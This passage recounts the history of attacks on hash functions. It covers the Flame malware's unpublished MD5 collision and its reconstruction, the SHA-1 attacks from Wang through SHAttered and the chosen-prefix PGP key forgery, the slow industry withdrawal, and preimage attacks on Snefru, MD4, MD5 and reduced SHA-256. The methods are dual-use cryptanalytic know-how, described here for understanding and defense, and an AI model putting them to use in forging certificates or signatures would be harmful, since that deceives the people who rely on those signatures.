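4. Run MD5 from there in both directions, using the guessed block. Each step is reversible for anyone who has the block. The backward steps give the chaining value that the missing file had before the block, and from this and the forward steps the program calculates the one it had afterwards.
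5. Compare that last value with the real file's chaining value after the block. If they are equal, the block completes a collision.

With an innocent file, a wrong guess would produce the right 128-bit value only by chance. Stevens's list for MD5 has 222 combinations of difference, step and working values, so he expects a false alarm about once in 10^36 blocks. The check takes about 224 times as long as computing the MD5 hash. For SHA-1, which had no known collisions at the time, he chose the 14 differences that seemed most promising for an attack, and the check takes about 15 times as long as hashing.

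Finding the last block of a collision gives the program the missing file's chaining value before that block, so it can work backwards through the earlier collision blocks. It can't recover anything before those blocks, which is why the beginning of Microsoft's license certificate is still missing. It would also miss an attack that uses a difference not on the list, or a collision found by brute force, which need not follow any of these patterns.

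Stevens proposed that software run this check whenever it verifies an MD5 or SHA-1 signature. Replacing a weak hash function protects new signatures, but people still rely on old ones, and a forger can backdate a forgery to look like one of them.

### An attack nobody had published

When Stevens ran the program on Flame's certificate, it found four consecutive collision blocks within 0.03 seconds. He had expected to see his own team's attack, because its software had been public since June 2009.

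Flame's blocks changed words 4, 11 and 14, exactly as in Wang's original collision, whereas the published chosen-prefix attacks changed either word 11 of each block or words 2, 4, 11 and 14. Near the start of each block, all 32 bits of one working value also differed between the two files. No known method of constructing differential paths produced this pattern, and it made the collision harder to find because it left fewer bits free. Stevens guessed that the pattern had made it easier for the attackers to join the beginning of a path to its end. With his own software, he found a replacement for the first path that needed 266 conditions in its first 24 steps instead of 328.

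Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, later reconstructed much of the attack from these four blocks. After the birthday search, the differences in two of the chaining value's four words, a and d, had a fixed form, while those in b and c still varied. The first two pairs of blocks removed the difference in c, apart from a known remainder, and let parts of b change at random. The last two pairs then removed the difference in b and the remainder in c. Because the attackers did not try to control all of b at the start, they needed much less computation to find the first two pairs.

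The attackers could also shift work between the two stages. A birthday search that leaves a simpler difference takes longer, but the blocks that remove it are then easier to find. Fillinger and Stevens calculated the cost of one collision for the settings that best fit the blocks, and for the cheapest settings possible:

| Chosen-prefix collision for MD5 | Calls to the compression function |
|---|---|
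| Published method with four pairs of blocks | 2^44.55 |
| Flame's method, cheapest settings | 2^46.6 |
| Flame's method, settings that best fit the blocks | 2^49.3 |
| RapidSSL forgery, with three pairs of blocks | about 2^51 |
| Brute force | 2^64.85 |

The best fit corresponds to about 40,000 hours on one processor core. An attacker with 560 cores could compute a collision every three days, which Fillinger and Stevens consider affordable even for a university research group. The published method would have needed about 1/27 as many operations, although Flame's method may have been better suited to cheap parallel hardware such as graphics cards.

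### What the attackers knew

The discovery of a previously unknown attack impressed cryptographers. In June 2012 CWI announced that the attack had required "world-class cryptanalysis". Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University told Communications of the ACM that very few organizations could develop new collision attacks, and that a state with considerable resources was very likely responsible. Matt Blaze of the University of Pennsylvania, quoted in Network Computing, could think of no other case outside espionage and war in which attackers had used unpublished cryptanalysis in the field. But he also found its use in Flame odd, since he would expect an intelligence agency to be reluctant to expose a new technique in malware.

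The reconstruction makes the attack look less advanced. Fillinger and Stevens agree that it required expertise, but they found no sign of techniques better than the published ones, and several parts were worse. They see no reason why the attackers would have hidden better methods. Only specialists in the field knew that a single file could reveal how its maker had computed a collision, and an attacker who worried about this could have used the public software. Stevens guesses that the attackers began work after his team published the first chosen-prefix collision and before it released the software in 2009. In that case, they would have had a working attack of their own and little reason to replace it.

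Flame is good evidence that a state can develop its own attack on a hash function and keep it secret for years, but weak evidence that secret research was ahead of public research. It also doesn't show how common such attacks are, because this one became known only after investigators had found the malware and obtained its certificate.

The attackers' effort also suggests that their capabilities were limited. An anonymous reviewer of the reconstruction pointed out that they would not have needed a new method if they had had enough computing power for brute force. A practical second-preimage attack on MD5 would have let them start from a certificate that Microsoft had already signed, instead of having to get one signed in a particular millisecond. Either they had no such attack or they were unwilling to risk revealing it.

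### Microsoft's response

Microsoft knew MD5 was dangerous and had been moving to stronger hash functions since at least 2008. It barred certificate authorities from using MD5 signatures from January 15, 2009, but overlooked its own licensing service. Windows also continued to accept MD5 signatures so that older files would still pass verification. CWI dates the collision to February 2010, when the forged certificate became valid. The attackers could have falsified that date, but they must have had the certificate by December 2010, when they signed the fake update. By then, more than six years had passed since Wang's collision and more than two since the RapidSSL forgery.

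On June 3, 2012, six days after the announcement of Flame, Microsoft (2012) released an update that made Windows reject three of the intermediate certificates behind the licensing system. It also stopped issuing license certificates that could sign code. Microsoft acted quickly because less skilled attackers could have copied the simpler version of the attack, which worked on older versions of Windows without a collision. On June 6, it publicly explained how the collision had worked.

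Microsoft also prepared stricter signature checks for Windows Update, but delayed them until most customers had installed the first update, according to Infosecurity Magazine. On July 10, it withdrew trust from more of its own certificate authorities after a routine review. According to Microsoft's *Unauthorized Digital Certificates Could Allow Spoofing* (2012), these authorities had not met its rules for secure storage, but the company knew of no misuse.

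Microsoft gave the licensing service a new root certificate that Windows computers do not trust, so they no longer trust software signed with the service's certificates. Microsoft signed the new certificates using SHA-1, for which cryptanalysts had published a theoretical collision attack seven years earlier.

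## SHA-1: from first theoretical attack to SHAttered and after

SHA-1, which Microsoft turned to in 2012, was a repaired version of SHA, a hash function that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in 1993 and that cryptographers now call SHA-0. SHA-0 resembled MD5 but had a 160-bit digest. Two years later the NSA replaced it with SHA-1, citing a newly discovered weakness that it refused to describe, as the cryptographer Bruce Schneier recalled in *February 2005 Archives* (2005).

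The two functions differ in one operation. Both cut a 512-bit block into sixteen words of 32 bits, m(0) to m(15), and compute another 64 words from these, so that each of their 80 steps has its own word. In SHA-1 the formula for the extra words is

m(i) = rot1[ m(i−3) ⊕ m(i−8) ⊕ m(i−14) ⊕ m(i−16) ],

where rot1 moves every bit one place to the left and brings the one that falls off round to the other end. SHA-0 has the same formula without rot1. Bits in different positions therefore never mix when SHA-0 computes its extra words. The last bit of each one depends only on the last bits of the first sixteen.

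That small change made SHA-1 much harder to attack than SHA-0. Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017), in *The first collision for full SHA-1*, put the best collision attack on SHA-0 at about 2^33.6 calls to the compression function, which a decent smartphone can compute in a reasonable time. The best attack on SHA-1 published by 2020 takes about 200 million times as many calls.

### Local collisions and disturbance vectors

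The reason lies in how the attacks work. Each step of SHA-1 computes a new 32-bit value from the previous five:

A(i+1) = rot5[A(i)] + f(A(i−1), A(i−2), A(i−3)) + A(i−4) + K(i) + m(i).

The formula leaves out a rotation of the three oldest values. As in MD5, K(i) is a constant and f changes from round to round.

Suppose the attacker flips one bit of m(i). The new value A(i+1) then differs in that bit, and the difference could spread because the next five steps all use A(i+1). But each of those steps also adds a message word, so the attacker can flip a suitable bit in each of the next five words to cancel the effect. After that, A(i+1) drops out of the calculation and the two computations agree again. Cryptanalysts call this combination of one disturbance and five corrections a local collision. It works only with a certain probability, because carries or the function f may change the difference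 before the correction is applied.

The attacker can't place local collisions freely, because they choose only the first sixteen words, and the formula for the extra words determines where differences appear in the other 64. To find arrangements that fit, they use a disturbance vector, a list of 80 words in which each 1 bit marks the start of a local collision. The vector must also obey this formula. The corrections then fit too, because they are copies of the vector, shifted by a few steps and rotated, and such copies still obey the formula.

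Every local collision after about the first 24 steps adds to the computation the attack needs, because from there on the attacker has to rely on chance, as in the late steps of MD5. A good disturbance vector therefore has few 1s in those steps. In SHA-0 an attacker can keep all the disturbances in one bit position, which leaves only 2^16 (65,536) vectors to examine. In SHA-1 the rotation moves disturbances into other positions, which makes such sparse vectors much harder to find.

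Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux introduced this method in a 1998 paper on SHA-0. The rotation added in SHA-1 makes exactly this kind of attack harder, so the NSA probably knew of something similar at least three years before the paper.

Two obstacles to attacking SHA-1 remained. In the first twenty steps, f sometimes cannot pass on a difference in the way a local collision requires. The vectors that require the least work also leave a difference at the end of the block, so they don't produce a collision. Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu overcame both obstacles in 2005. For the first ten to fifteen steps, they replaced local collisions with an irregular path that could lead from any starting difference to the one they needed. Such a path is very unlikely to occur by chance, but the attacker can make it occur because they control the message in those steps.

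As in the MD5 attack, they used two pairs of blocks. The first pair leaves a small difference δ in the chaining value. The second pair starts with δ and follows the same disturbance vector with the signs reversed, so its 80 steps end with a difference of −δ. SHA-1 then adds the old chaining value to the result, and the differences cancel because δ + (−δ) = 0.

### Twelve years from theory to practice

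Wang's team estimated that their attack needed 2^69 operations, about 2,000 times fewer than brute force. In 2005, Schneier estimated that a machine costing $25 million to $38 million could do that many in 56 hours, extrapolating from a machine that had broken DES, an older cipher, in 1999. He quoted Jon Callas of the encryption company PGP, who said, "It's time to walk, but not run, to the fire exits." Schneier likewise saw no cause for panic but urged everyone to move away from SHA-1.

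For the next decade, the full attack required too much computing power to carry out, so researchers attacked shortened versions of SHA-1. They found collisions for 64 of the 80 steps in 2006, 70 in 2007, 73 in 2010 and 75 in 2011. The 75-step collision took 2^57.7 operations.

The estimate for all 80 steps fell more slowly. Mironov's survey mentions a figure of 2^63 from later in 2005, but the history by Stevens and colleagues goes straight from 2^69 to the 2^61 attack that Marc Stevens published in 2013. Earlier researchers had estimated the chance of success by treating local collisions more or less separately. Stevens calculated it for all of them together, including every way carries could alter the path, which let him choose the conditions that made success most likely.

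In 2015, *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, by Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, presented the first collision in SHA-1's complete compression function. In a free-start collision the attacker also chooses the chaining values, so the result did not give two files with the same digest. The first real SHA-1 collision followed in less than two years, compared with eleven years for MD5 after den Boer and Bosselaers published a similar result in 1993.

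| Year | Attack on SHA-1 | Calls to the compression function | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2005 | Collision by brute force | 2^80 | No |
| 2005 | Collision (Wang, Yin and Yu) | 2^69 | No |
| 2013 | Collision (Stevens) | 2^61 | No |
| 2015 | Free-start collision | 2^57.5 | Yes |
| 2017 | Collision (SHAttered) | 2^63.1 | Yes |
| 2019 | Chosen-prefix collision | 2^67.1 | No |
| 2020 | Collision (Leurent and Peyrin) | 2^61.2 | No |
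| 2020 | Chosen-prefix collision (Leurent and Peyrin) | 2^63.4 | Yes |

The 2017 figure is higher than the 2013 figure because the earlier estimate was for ordinary processors. Graphics processors (GPUs) are much faster, but they lose more speed on a complicated attack than on plain hashing, so cryptanalysts get a higher figure when they measure the attack in equivalent hash computations. The 2013 estimate also left out the inefficiency of running a huge computation across several data centers.

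### SHAttered

On February 23, 2017, researchers from CWI and Google announced the first SHA-1 collision, which they named SHAttered. They published two PDF files that display different content but have the same SHA-1 digest. Their *We have broken SHA-1 in practice* (2017) gives the example of a swindler who moves a signature from a low-rent contract to a high-rent one.

This was an identical-prefix collision. Both files begin with the same 192 bytes, which contain the PDF header, the start of a JPEG image and the words "SHA-1 is dead!!!!!" The files differ only within the next 128 bytes, which hold the two colliding blocks, but the team needed the files to display entirely different pictures.

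The two SHAttered PDFs show different pictures because of a JPEG comment, a field that image viewers skip. The common prefix ends partway through the number that gives the comment's length, and the first colliding byte completes it, making the length 383 in one file and 371 in the other. A viewer therefore resumes reading at a different place in each file, and from there the shared data leads it to one picture or the other. A commenter quoted by Tsai (2017) found that this JPEG takes up 421,385 bytes of each PDF.

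Adding the same data to the end of both files preserves the collision, so anyone can put two other pictures after the same 320 bytes and get a new pair of colliding PDFs with almost no computation.

Google (2017) called the computation one of the largest ever completed. It took about 2^63, or nine quintillion, SHA-1 computations, and the team did it in two phases:

1. They searched for the first pair of blocks on ordinary processors at eight Google sites, dividing the work into jobs of about an hour so that a failed machine would waste little time. They found a pair after 3,583 core-years. They then spent another 2,987 core-years on an alternative first pair, to have more freedom in the next phase. Together these make up the 6,500 CPU-years that the announcement mentions.
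2. They searched for the second pair on GPUs, which took about 110 GPU-years. This phase was harder to prepare because its path had to start from the exact chaining values that the first phase had produced. At one point the conditions for the first few steps contradicted each other, and the team had to develop a new technique to save the project.

By comparison, brute force would have taken 12 million GPU-years. Stevens and colleagues estimated that renting the GPUs for the second phase from Amazon would have cost $560,000 at the normal price, or $110,000 for an attacker who waited for cheap spare capacity. They were lucky, since the second phase should take about 2.5 times as long on average.

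The first damage was accidental. Subversion, a system that programmers use to track changes to their code, used SHA-1 to recognize duplicate files and stored only one copy of files with the same digest. When the two PDFs were added to the Subversion repository of WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari browser, they corrupted it. SHAttered reports that in some cases such corruption also prevented programmers from submitting further changes. Subversion's developers fixed the problem in versions 1.9.6 and 1.8.18. The incident shows that collisions can cause harm even where SHA-1 is not used for signatures.

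Git, the most popular system of this kind, relies on SHA-1 even more heavily, because it identifies every file and saved version by its SHA-1 digest. The two PDFs did not harm Git, because it hashes a short header before each file, so the colliding blocks no longer start from the chaining value for which the team had computed them. An attacker would need to compute a new collision, but could then make two repositories whose latest versions had the same digest, one with harmless code and one with a back door.

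### How good were the forecasts?

In October 2012, Schneier published a forecast by Jesse Walker, an engineer at Intel, in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*. Walker estimated the processor cycles needed for Stevens's attack, which he took to require 2^60 operations, and the cost of renting servers to run them. He assumed that rents would stay the same while computing power doubled every 18 months. He put the cost of a collision at $2.77 million in 2012, $700,000 by 2015, $173,000 by 2018 and $43,000 by 2021. Walker concluded that organized criminals could afford a collision by 2018 and a university research project could by 2021.

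His method gives about $275,000 for 2017, between the two rental estimates for SHAttered's GPU phase. In a note added to *SHA-1 Collision Found*, Schneier (2017) called the forecast "pretty accurate".

Much of that accuracy was luck. Walker assumed that SHA-1 needed 2^14 cycles (about 16,000) per block. One reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that a recent Intel processor needed about 2^8 (256), and the speeds that Stevens and colleagues measured in 2017 come to about 220. This error made Walker's forecast roughly 70 times too high. Another reader objected that the server Amazon rented at the price Walker used was only about a tenth as powerful as the one he had assumed. SHAttered also took about nine times as many operations as Walker had allowed for. Together, these two errors made the forecast too low by a factor of about 90, which nearly canceled the first error.

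Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin made a better estimate in 2015, using measurements from real GPUs. According to Threatpost's *Practical SHA-1 Collision Months, Not Years, Away*, they expected a collision to take 49 to 78 days on 512 GPUs and to cost $75,000 to $120,000. That is 69 to 109 GPU-years, very close to what SHAttered used, though with average luck the SHAttered team would have exceeded the estimate. Schneier told Threatpost that the 2012 forecast had accounted for faster computers but not for better attacks, which he said nobody can predict.

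In 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin put the cost of an ordinary collision at $11,000, while Walker's method gives about $69,000 for that year. Most of the difference came from a better attack, which took about one-eleventh as many operations as SHAttered's method on the same type of GPU. Defenders can therefore use computing prices to forecast when a known attack will become affordable, but the forecast gives only the latest likely date for an affordable collision.

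### A chosen-prefix collision and a forged key

Leurent and Peyrin (2020), in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, computed a chosen-prefix collision. As in the MD5 attacks, they used a birthday search and then a series of block pairs to remove the remaining difference. Only the last pair had to produce one exact difference. The earlier pairs could produce any of a large number of useful differences, so they took much less computation to find.

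The researchers rented 900 Nvidia GTX 1060s, consumer graphics cards that were much cheaper than the professional GPUs that large cloud companies rent out. The birthday search began in late July 2019 and took 34 days, longer than expected. Finding the nine block pairs took most of September, partly because the cards often sat idle while the researchers prepared each search by hand. They paid about $75,600 for two months' rental, but estimated that repeating the work at the lower prices at the end of the year would cost only about $45,000.

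Leurent and Peyrin used the collision to attack PGP, a system for encrypting and signing email and software. PGP users can vouch for each other by signing a file that ties a person's name or picture to a public key. For the attack, they made two keys. Key B carried the name and picture of its owner, Bob, who plays the attacker. Key A carried the name of the victim, Alice, but Bob knew its private key too. The file tying key A to Alice's name had the same SHA-1 digest as the file tying key B to Bob's picture. If somebody checks Bob's identity and signs his picture, Bob can copy the signature to key A and pass himself off as Alice.

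The trick depends on the keys having different lengths. Key A contains an 8,192-bit number and key B a 6,144-bit number, so key B ends well before key A's number does. Bob's picture begins where key B ends, and in key A the same bytes are part of the number, where they look as random as the rest. The end of key A and Alice's name come after the marker that ends Bob's picture, and programs that display JPEG images usually ignore anything after that marker. As in the RapidSSL forgery, the attackers chose the last part of each number so that they knew its prime factors. Choosing these parts took a few minutes.

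This forgery was more dangerous than the RapidSSL one in one respect, because an attacker could reuse a single collision against any number of people. PGP hashes the key before the name, so the same collision works with any name. A website certificate gives the name first, which limits a collision to the name the attacker chose in advance. Leurent and Peyrin dated their own keys far in the future to prevent misuse.

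Leurent and Peyrin (2020), in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, concluded that SHA-1 signatures now offered "virtually no security in practice". The cryptographer Peter Gutmann (2020), in *Recent improvements on SHA-1 attacks*, objected that this was true only if the attacker had two months and tens of thousands of dollars to prepare. His objection is strong for protocols such as TLS, where the attacker would have to compute the collision in the seconds or minutes before a connection times out. It is weaker for PGP, where the attacker can take as long as needed to prepare and can spread the cost over many victims.

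As a precaution, older versions of TLS signed an MD5 digest and a SHA-1 digest together. Leurent and Peyrin also estimated that an attacker could use Joux's method of chaining collisions to find two messages that agree in both digests for about $720,000. Finding a collision in an ideal hash function with a digest of the same total length would require 2^144 operations.

They also estimate that the same method could have produced a chosen-prefix collision in 2010 for a few million dollars, using a cluster of PlayStation 3 consoles like the one used against RapidSSL. SHA-1 was then the most widely used hash function, and the publicly known attacks were too expensive for anyone to carry out. There is no evidence that anyone had found this cheaper attack, but a state could easily have afforded it, and Flame's creators were using an unpublished attack on MD5 to forge their Microsoft certificate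 that same year.

Leurent and Peyrin expected cheaper hardware alone to bring the price of a chosen-prefix collision below $10,000 by 2025. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview had improved attacks on SHA-1 and two other algorithms by less than a factor of ten. Anthropic described the improvements as fairly limited and did not specify which kind of attack on SHA-1 had improved. Even a tenfold saving on collisions would matter little to defenders, since an ordinary collision already cost only about as much as a used car in 2020.

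### A slow withdrawal

As early as 2006, NIST urged a rapid move to the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256, for digital signatures. It formally discouraged new SHA-1 signatures in 2011 and prohibited them from the end of 2013.

Website certificates took longer to move off SHA-1. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, decided in October 2014 to phase it out. A year later some members proposed letting authorities issue SHA-1 certificates through 2016, but they dropped the idea almost as soon as the free-start collision appeared. Even so, a message on the Forum's mailing list in December 2016 referred to removing SHA-1 "before it has actually shown true weakness". Gervase Markham replied with Walker's forecast, and Abalea (2016), in *Posted on behalf of customer*, replied with the newer forecast of $75,000 to $120,000. SHAttered was announced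 ten weeks later. Chrome had begun treating websites with SHA-1 certificates as insecure in January 2017, and Firefox did so the day after the announcement.

By then the Forum also required authorities to put at least 64 random bits in the serial number of each website certificate, which prevents the kind of forgery that succeeded against RapidSSL. A SHA-1 certificate from an authority that followed this rule was therefore fairly safe even after SHAttered.

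SHA-1 persisted outside the browser. In 2017 up to 10 percent of credit card payment systems still used SHA-1 certificates, according to Stevens and colleagues. Leurent and Peyrin found in early 2020 that people could still buy such certificates and that 18 percent of top-level internet domains, such as .com, used SHA-1 to sign address records. GnuPG, the most common free version of PGP, stopped accepting recent SHA-1 signatures on identities in November 2019, after Leurent and Peyrin had warned its developers. Firefox itself still had to allow SHA-1 signatures because Mozilla had been using them for browser extensions, a contributor explained in *SHA1 removal due to new NIST requirements*, a Mozilla bug report prompted by NIST's latest rules.

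Git's developers faced a harder task than the browser makers. Git names every saved version by a digest that depends on its files and the version before it, so changing the hash function changes every name in a project's history. As a stopgap, Git adopted an implementation of SHA-1 with Stevens's collision detection. Git 2.29, released in October 2020, added experimental support for SHA-256 repositories, but these could not exchange data with SHA-1 repositories. The developers later planned to make SHA-256 the default for new repositories in Git 3.0, though existing repositories would still need to be converted.

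In December 2022, NIST announced that it would end all remaining uses of SHA-1 by December 31, 2030. After that date, the US government will not buy cryptographic modules (the certified components that do a product's encryption and signing) that still use SHA-1. NIST advised companies to submit modules without SHA-1 well before the deadline because a backlog often builds up as a deadline approaches. Some suppliers have moved sooner. In *FIPS 140-3 and SHA-1 Retirement*, for example, wolfSSL promised to leave SHA-1 out of every module it submitted from the end of 2025.

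NIST kept the 2030 date when it updated the announcement in April 2026. It had decided in March 2023 to remove SHA-1 from its hash standard, according to its *Decision to Revise FIPS 180-4, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2023), but three years later it still listed the new version among its plans. Barker and Roginsky (2024) included a schedule for the withdrawal in a wider draft guide to replacing old algorithms. The guide was still a draft in the middle of 2026, according to the security firm Encryption Consulting (2026).

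SHA-1 remains an approved algorithm for some purposes until the deadline. In *Openssl 3.5 FIPS and SHA-1*, Goldman (2026) asked a mailing list in January whether this was really true. Martin Bonner replied that it was, for uses that depend only on the difficulty of matching a given message or digest. NIST will keep the specification available after 2030 because people may still need SHA-1 to handle data protected with it before then.

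## Matching a given digest: the attack that has rarely succeeded

NIST can still approve SHA-1 for these uses because matching an existing digest is much harder than finding a collision. *Lessons From The History Of Attacks On Secure Hash Functions* (Electric Coin Co., 2017), by Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn of the cryptocurrency project Zcash, compares the two kinds of attack across 21 functions. Twelve of them date from 1989 to 1998, and the paper rates nine of these unsafe against collisions, two doubtful and only one, Tiger, safe. One of the nine, MD2, is unsafe only because its 128-bit digest is too short. The best known collision attack on it was still brute force, which takes about 2^64 computations, but by 2014 the Bitcoin network was doing that many about every ten minutes.

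Against preimages and second preimages, Wilcox-O'Hearn rated just one of the 21 functions unsafe. This was Snefru, one of the oldest.

### Snefru

Ralph Merkle published the hash function Snefru in 1990. Its compression function treats a 128-bit chaining value and a 384-bit message block as sixteen 32-bit words and scrambles them in passes of 64 rounds. The original version makes two passes. Each round uses one byte of one word to look up an entry in a fixed table, then XORs that entry into the two neighboring words. After the final pass, the function combines the last four words with the old chaining value to produce the new one.

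Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon broke this version with differential cryptanalysis, the general method that Wang later used against MD5. Biham explains in *New Techniques for Cryptanalysis of Hash Functions and Improved Attacks on Snefru* how the attack finds a second preimage. The attacker changes a few bytes of the given block, choosing bytes that the function does not look up until round 53. The difference then spreads from word to word, and the attacker has to keep it out of the last four words. It stays out if, at five points in the two passes, a table entry cancels the difference in the next byte to be looked up. Each cancellation has a 1 in 256 chance. The attacker can guarantee the first two by choosing the changes carefully, so about one attempt in 2^24 succeeds. The attack takes about 2^25 (33 million) computations, while brute force would take 2^128.

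With more passes, the attack takes much more computation. Biham gives 2^56 computations for three passes and 2^88 to 2^112 for four. In 2008 he still considered a later version with eight passes secure.

Finding a preimage without a file to start from was harder, even for two-pass Snefru. Biham could find a block that takes the compression function from a given chaining value to a given output in about 2^32 computations. But Snefru's final block contains only the length of the file, so an attacker can't choose its contents freely. Biham therefore used a file whose length, written in binary, is exactly the block he needed. The file consists of one block repeated about 2^374 times, so sending it would take far longer than finding a shorter preimage by brute force.

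Snefru's designer could not have tested it against differential cryptanalysis, which academic researchers discovered only in 1990. This does not fully explain why Snefru was broken, because MD4 is just as old and nobody has published a practical way to match the MD4 digest of an ordinary file. Yet MD4 is even weaker than Snefru against collision attacks, and cryptanalysts can find MD4 collisions by hand.

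### Controlling one message instead of two

The differential attack on Snefru works on almost any block, because the attacker can choose the changes to suit the block. The attacks on MD5 and SHA-1 work only if the original message satisfies a long list of conditions. An attacker looking for a collision can write the message to fit them, but one who wants a second preimage must use the original message as it is. One of the paths in the Flame collision had 328 conditions in its first 24 steps. If each holds half the time, an existing block satisfies them all about once in 2^328 cases.

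MD4 has paths with far fewer conditions, and about one block in 2^56 satisfies all the conditions of the best-known path by chance. An attacker could therefore search a long enough file for such a block. Guo, Ling and colleagues list an attack of this kind in *Advanced Meet-in-the-Middle Preimage Attacks* at about 2^56 computations, but the file would have to be about 2^56 blocks long, or more than four exabytes. Wilcox-O'Hearn left out attacks with requirements like this.

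The attacker also can't use the birthday paradox, because every trial has to match one given digest. An attacker who has only the digest has no original message, so there is no difference between two messages to follow. Preimage attacks on the MD4 family therefore use another method.

### Meeting in the middle

The method relies on the fact that each step of these functions is reversible for anyone who knows the message block. Since MD5 adds the old chaining value at the end, an attacker who wants a particular digest knows what the values before the first step and after the last step must add up to. This lets them treat the steps as a ring, with the last step leading back to the first, and start anywhere on it:

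1. Choose two message words, p and q, and a starting point from which a long stretch of steps in one direction does not use p, and a long stretch in the other does not use q.
2. Fix all the other message words and the working values at the starting point.
3. Compute forward for 2^l values of q and backward for 2^l values of p, and list the results.
4. Look for a match between the two lists where the calculations meet. If there is none, change the fixed values and start again.

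Each pass takes about 2^l computations but tests 2^(2l) combinations of p and q, so the search is up to 2^l times faster than brute force. Suitable words are hard to find because MD5 uses every message word once in each of its four rounds.

Sasaki and Aoki (2009), in *Finding Preimages in Full MD5 Faster Than Exhaustive Search*, did this for all 64 steps by letting the two stretches overlap near the starting point and comparing only some of the bits where they meet. Their search takes 2^116.9 computations, but the block it finds produces the desired digest only from a chaining value that the attacker can't choose. To get a real preimage, the attacker collects about 47 such blocks, each with its own chaining value, then tries ordinary first blocks until one leads from MD5's fixed starting value to one of those 47 chaining values. Each stage takes about 2^122.4 computations, for a total of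 2^123.4.

That is 24 times fewer than brute force. An installation that computes 10^18 digests a second would still need about 440 billion years and some 1.5 petabytes of memory. In *Meet-in-the-Middle Preimage Attacks Revisited*, Sasaki, Komatsubara and colleagues later reduced the memory by a factor of 2^32, so memory was no longer an obstacle, but computing time still was.

Preimage attacks on MD5 advanced quickly from 26 steps in 2007 to 63 in 2008 and all 64 in 2009, but then progress nearly stopped. The 2009 attack was still the best that Wilcox-O'Hearn listed eight years later, whereas the computation needed to find MD5 collisions had fallen by a factor of millions within five years. In practice, researchers have inverted only 29 of the 64 steps.

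Cryptanalysts may have put less work into preimages, since collisions are easier to find. Before 2008 this could have explained much of why collision attacks had succeeded more often, because nobody had published a preimage attack on even the full MD4. It explains less now, because cryptanalysts have since spent many years on the meet-in-the-middle method. Their attacks improve on brute force for several functions, but none of them is practical.

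### Does a slightly faster search count as a break?

Wilcox-O'Hearn lists several of these attacks but rates the functions safe from them. He counts an attack as cheaper than brute force only if its time multiplied by its memory is less than the cost of a brute-force search, because an attacker who can afford an enormous memory could instead buy processors and run a brute-force search on all of them at once.

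| Function | Brute force | Time of best attack listed | Memory | Time × memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snefru, two passes | 2^128 | 2^25 | negligible | 2^25 |
| MD2 | 2^128 | 2^72 | 2^72 | 2^144 |
| MD4 | 2^128 | 2^95 | 2^38 | 2^133 |
| MD5 | 2^128 | 2^123 | 2^48 | 2^171 |
| Tiger | 2^192 | 2^189 | 2^8 | 2^197 |
| GOST | 2^256 | 2^192 | 2^70 | 2^262 |

The rule matters most for MD2. At the speed of the Bitcoin network in 2014, 2^72 computations would take less than two days. But the attack would also need 76 billion terabytes of memory, even if each unit of memory held only one 16-byte digest. It makes sense to count memory here because the memory requirement prevents the attack.

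The rule seems too strict for MD4, Tiger and GOST because it assumes a unit of memory costs as much as a processor that computes hashes. If memory costs less than 1/64 as much, which is realistic for a few bytes of storage, all three attacks beat brute force. The MD5 attack fails the test by a wide margin with the memory in the table. With the reduced memory, its product is still about 2^139, roughly 2,000 times the figure for brute force.

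Cryptanalysts usually call any attack faster than brute force a break, counting only the time it takes. By this convention, MD2, MD4 and MD5 all have theoretical preimage breaks. Sasaki and Aoki therefore described MD4's preimage resistance as broken, while conceding that such attacks did not matter to industry. NIST also required candidates for its SHA-3 standard to resist preimage attacks up to the full 2^n operations for an n-bit digest.

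The convention gives designers an early warning, since a function that falls short of its promised strength may have further weaknesses. Wilcox-O'Hearn's rule is closer to measuring the resources an attacker would need. By either standard, Snefru is the only function in his survey for which anyone could feasibly match the digest of an ordinary file.

Guo, Ling and colleagues also found that after a one-time preparation of 2^128 computations, with 2^81 results stored, an attacker can find each new MD4 preimage in 2^78.4 computations. The preparation takes as much work as a brute-force attack, so the method could save work only against many digests.

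### The attacks of 2026

In 2009, Sasaki and Aoki searched by hand for ways to let the two stretches overlap. Guo, Li and colleagues wrote software that designs whole attacks, described in *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (2026). It tracks which bits the attacker still knows in each direction as the function adds, rotates and combines words, and it finds the best attack of this type within hours. They used it to improve the preimage attack on full MD5 and to find the first preimage attacks on 46 and 47 of SHA-256's 64 steps and on 51 of SHA-512's 80. The previous records were 45 and 50 steps, and no one had improved the theoretical preimage attacks on these functions for a decade.

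Wain (2026), in *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding*, compares the costs for SHA-256 and reports two attacks that he carried out himself:

| Steps of SHA-256 | Cost of a preimage | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | typically 20 seconds on one processor core, after 18 seconds of preparation | Yes |
| 20 | 2^46.6 | Yes |
| 24 | 2^240 | No |
| 43 | 2^254.9 | No |
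| 45 | 2^255.5 | No |
| 46 | 2^254.5 | No |
| 47 | 2^255.6 | No |
| 64 (full function) | 2^256 (brute force) | No |

The 47-step attack saves only about a quarter of the work of brute force. It is a real advance in technique, but the step count makes SHA-256 look closer to being broken than it is. *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers fewer steps, but a collision attack has to take less work than 2^128 hash computations, rather than 2^256.

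Wain's own attacks produce actual messages. For 20 steps, he could find a message with any digest he chose in 9 to 22 hours on one Nvidia L4 graphics processor. The best attack on 24 steps in his comparison takes 2^240 computations, far more than anyone could ever perform.

### Very long files

Each of these attacks exploits the details of a particular function. In *Second Preimages on n-Bit Hash Functions for Much Less than 2^n Work*, Kelsey and Schneier (2005) describe an attack that works on every Merkle–Damgård function whose chaining value is no longer than its digest, including MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256. The attack takes less computation as the file gets longer, so it matters for large files such as AI model weights.

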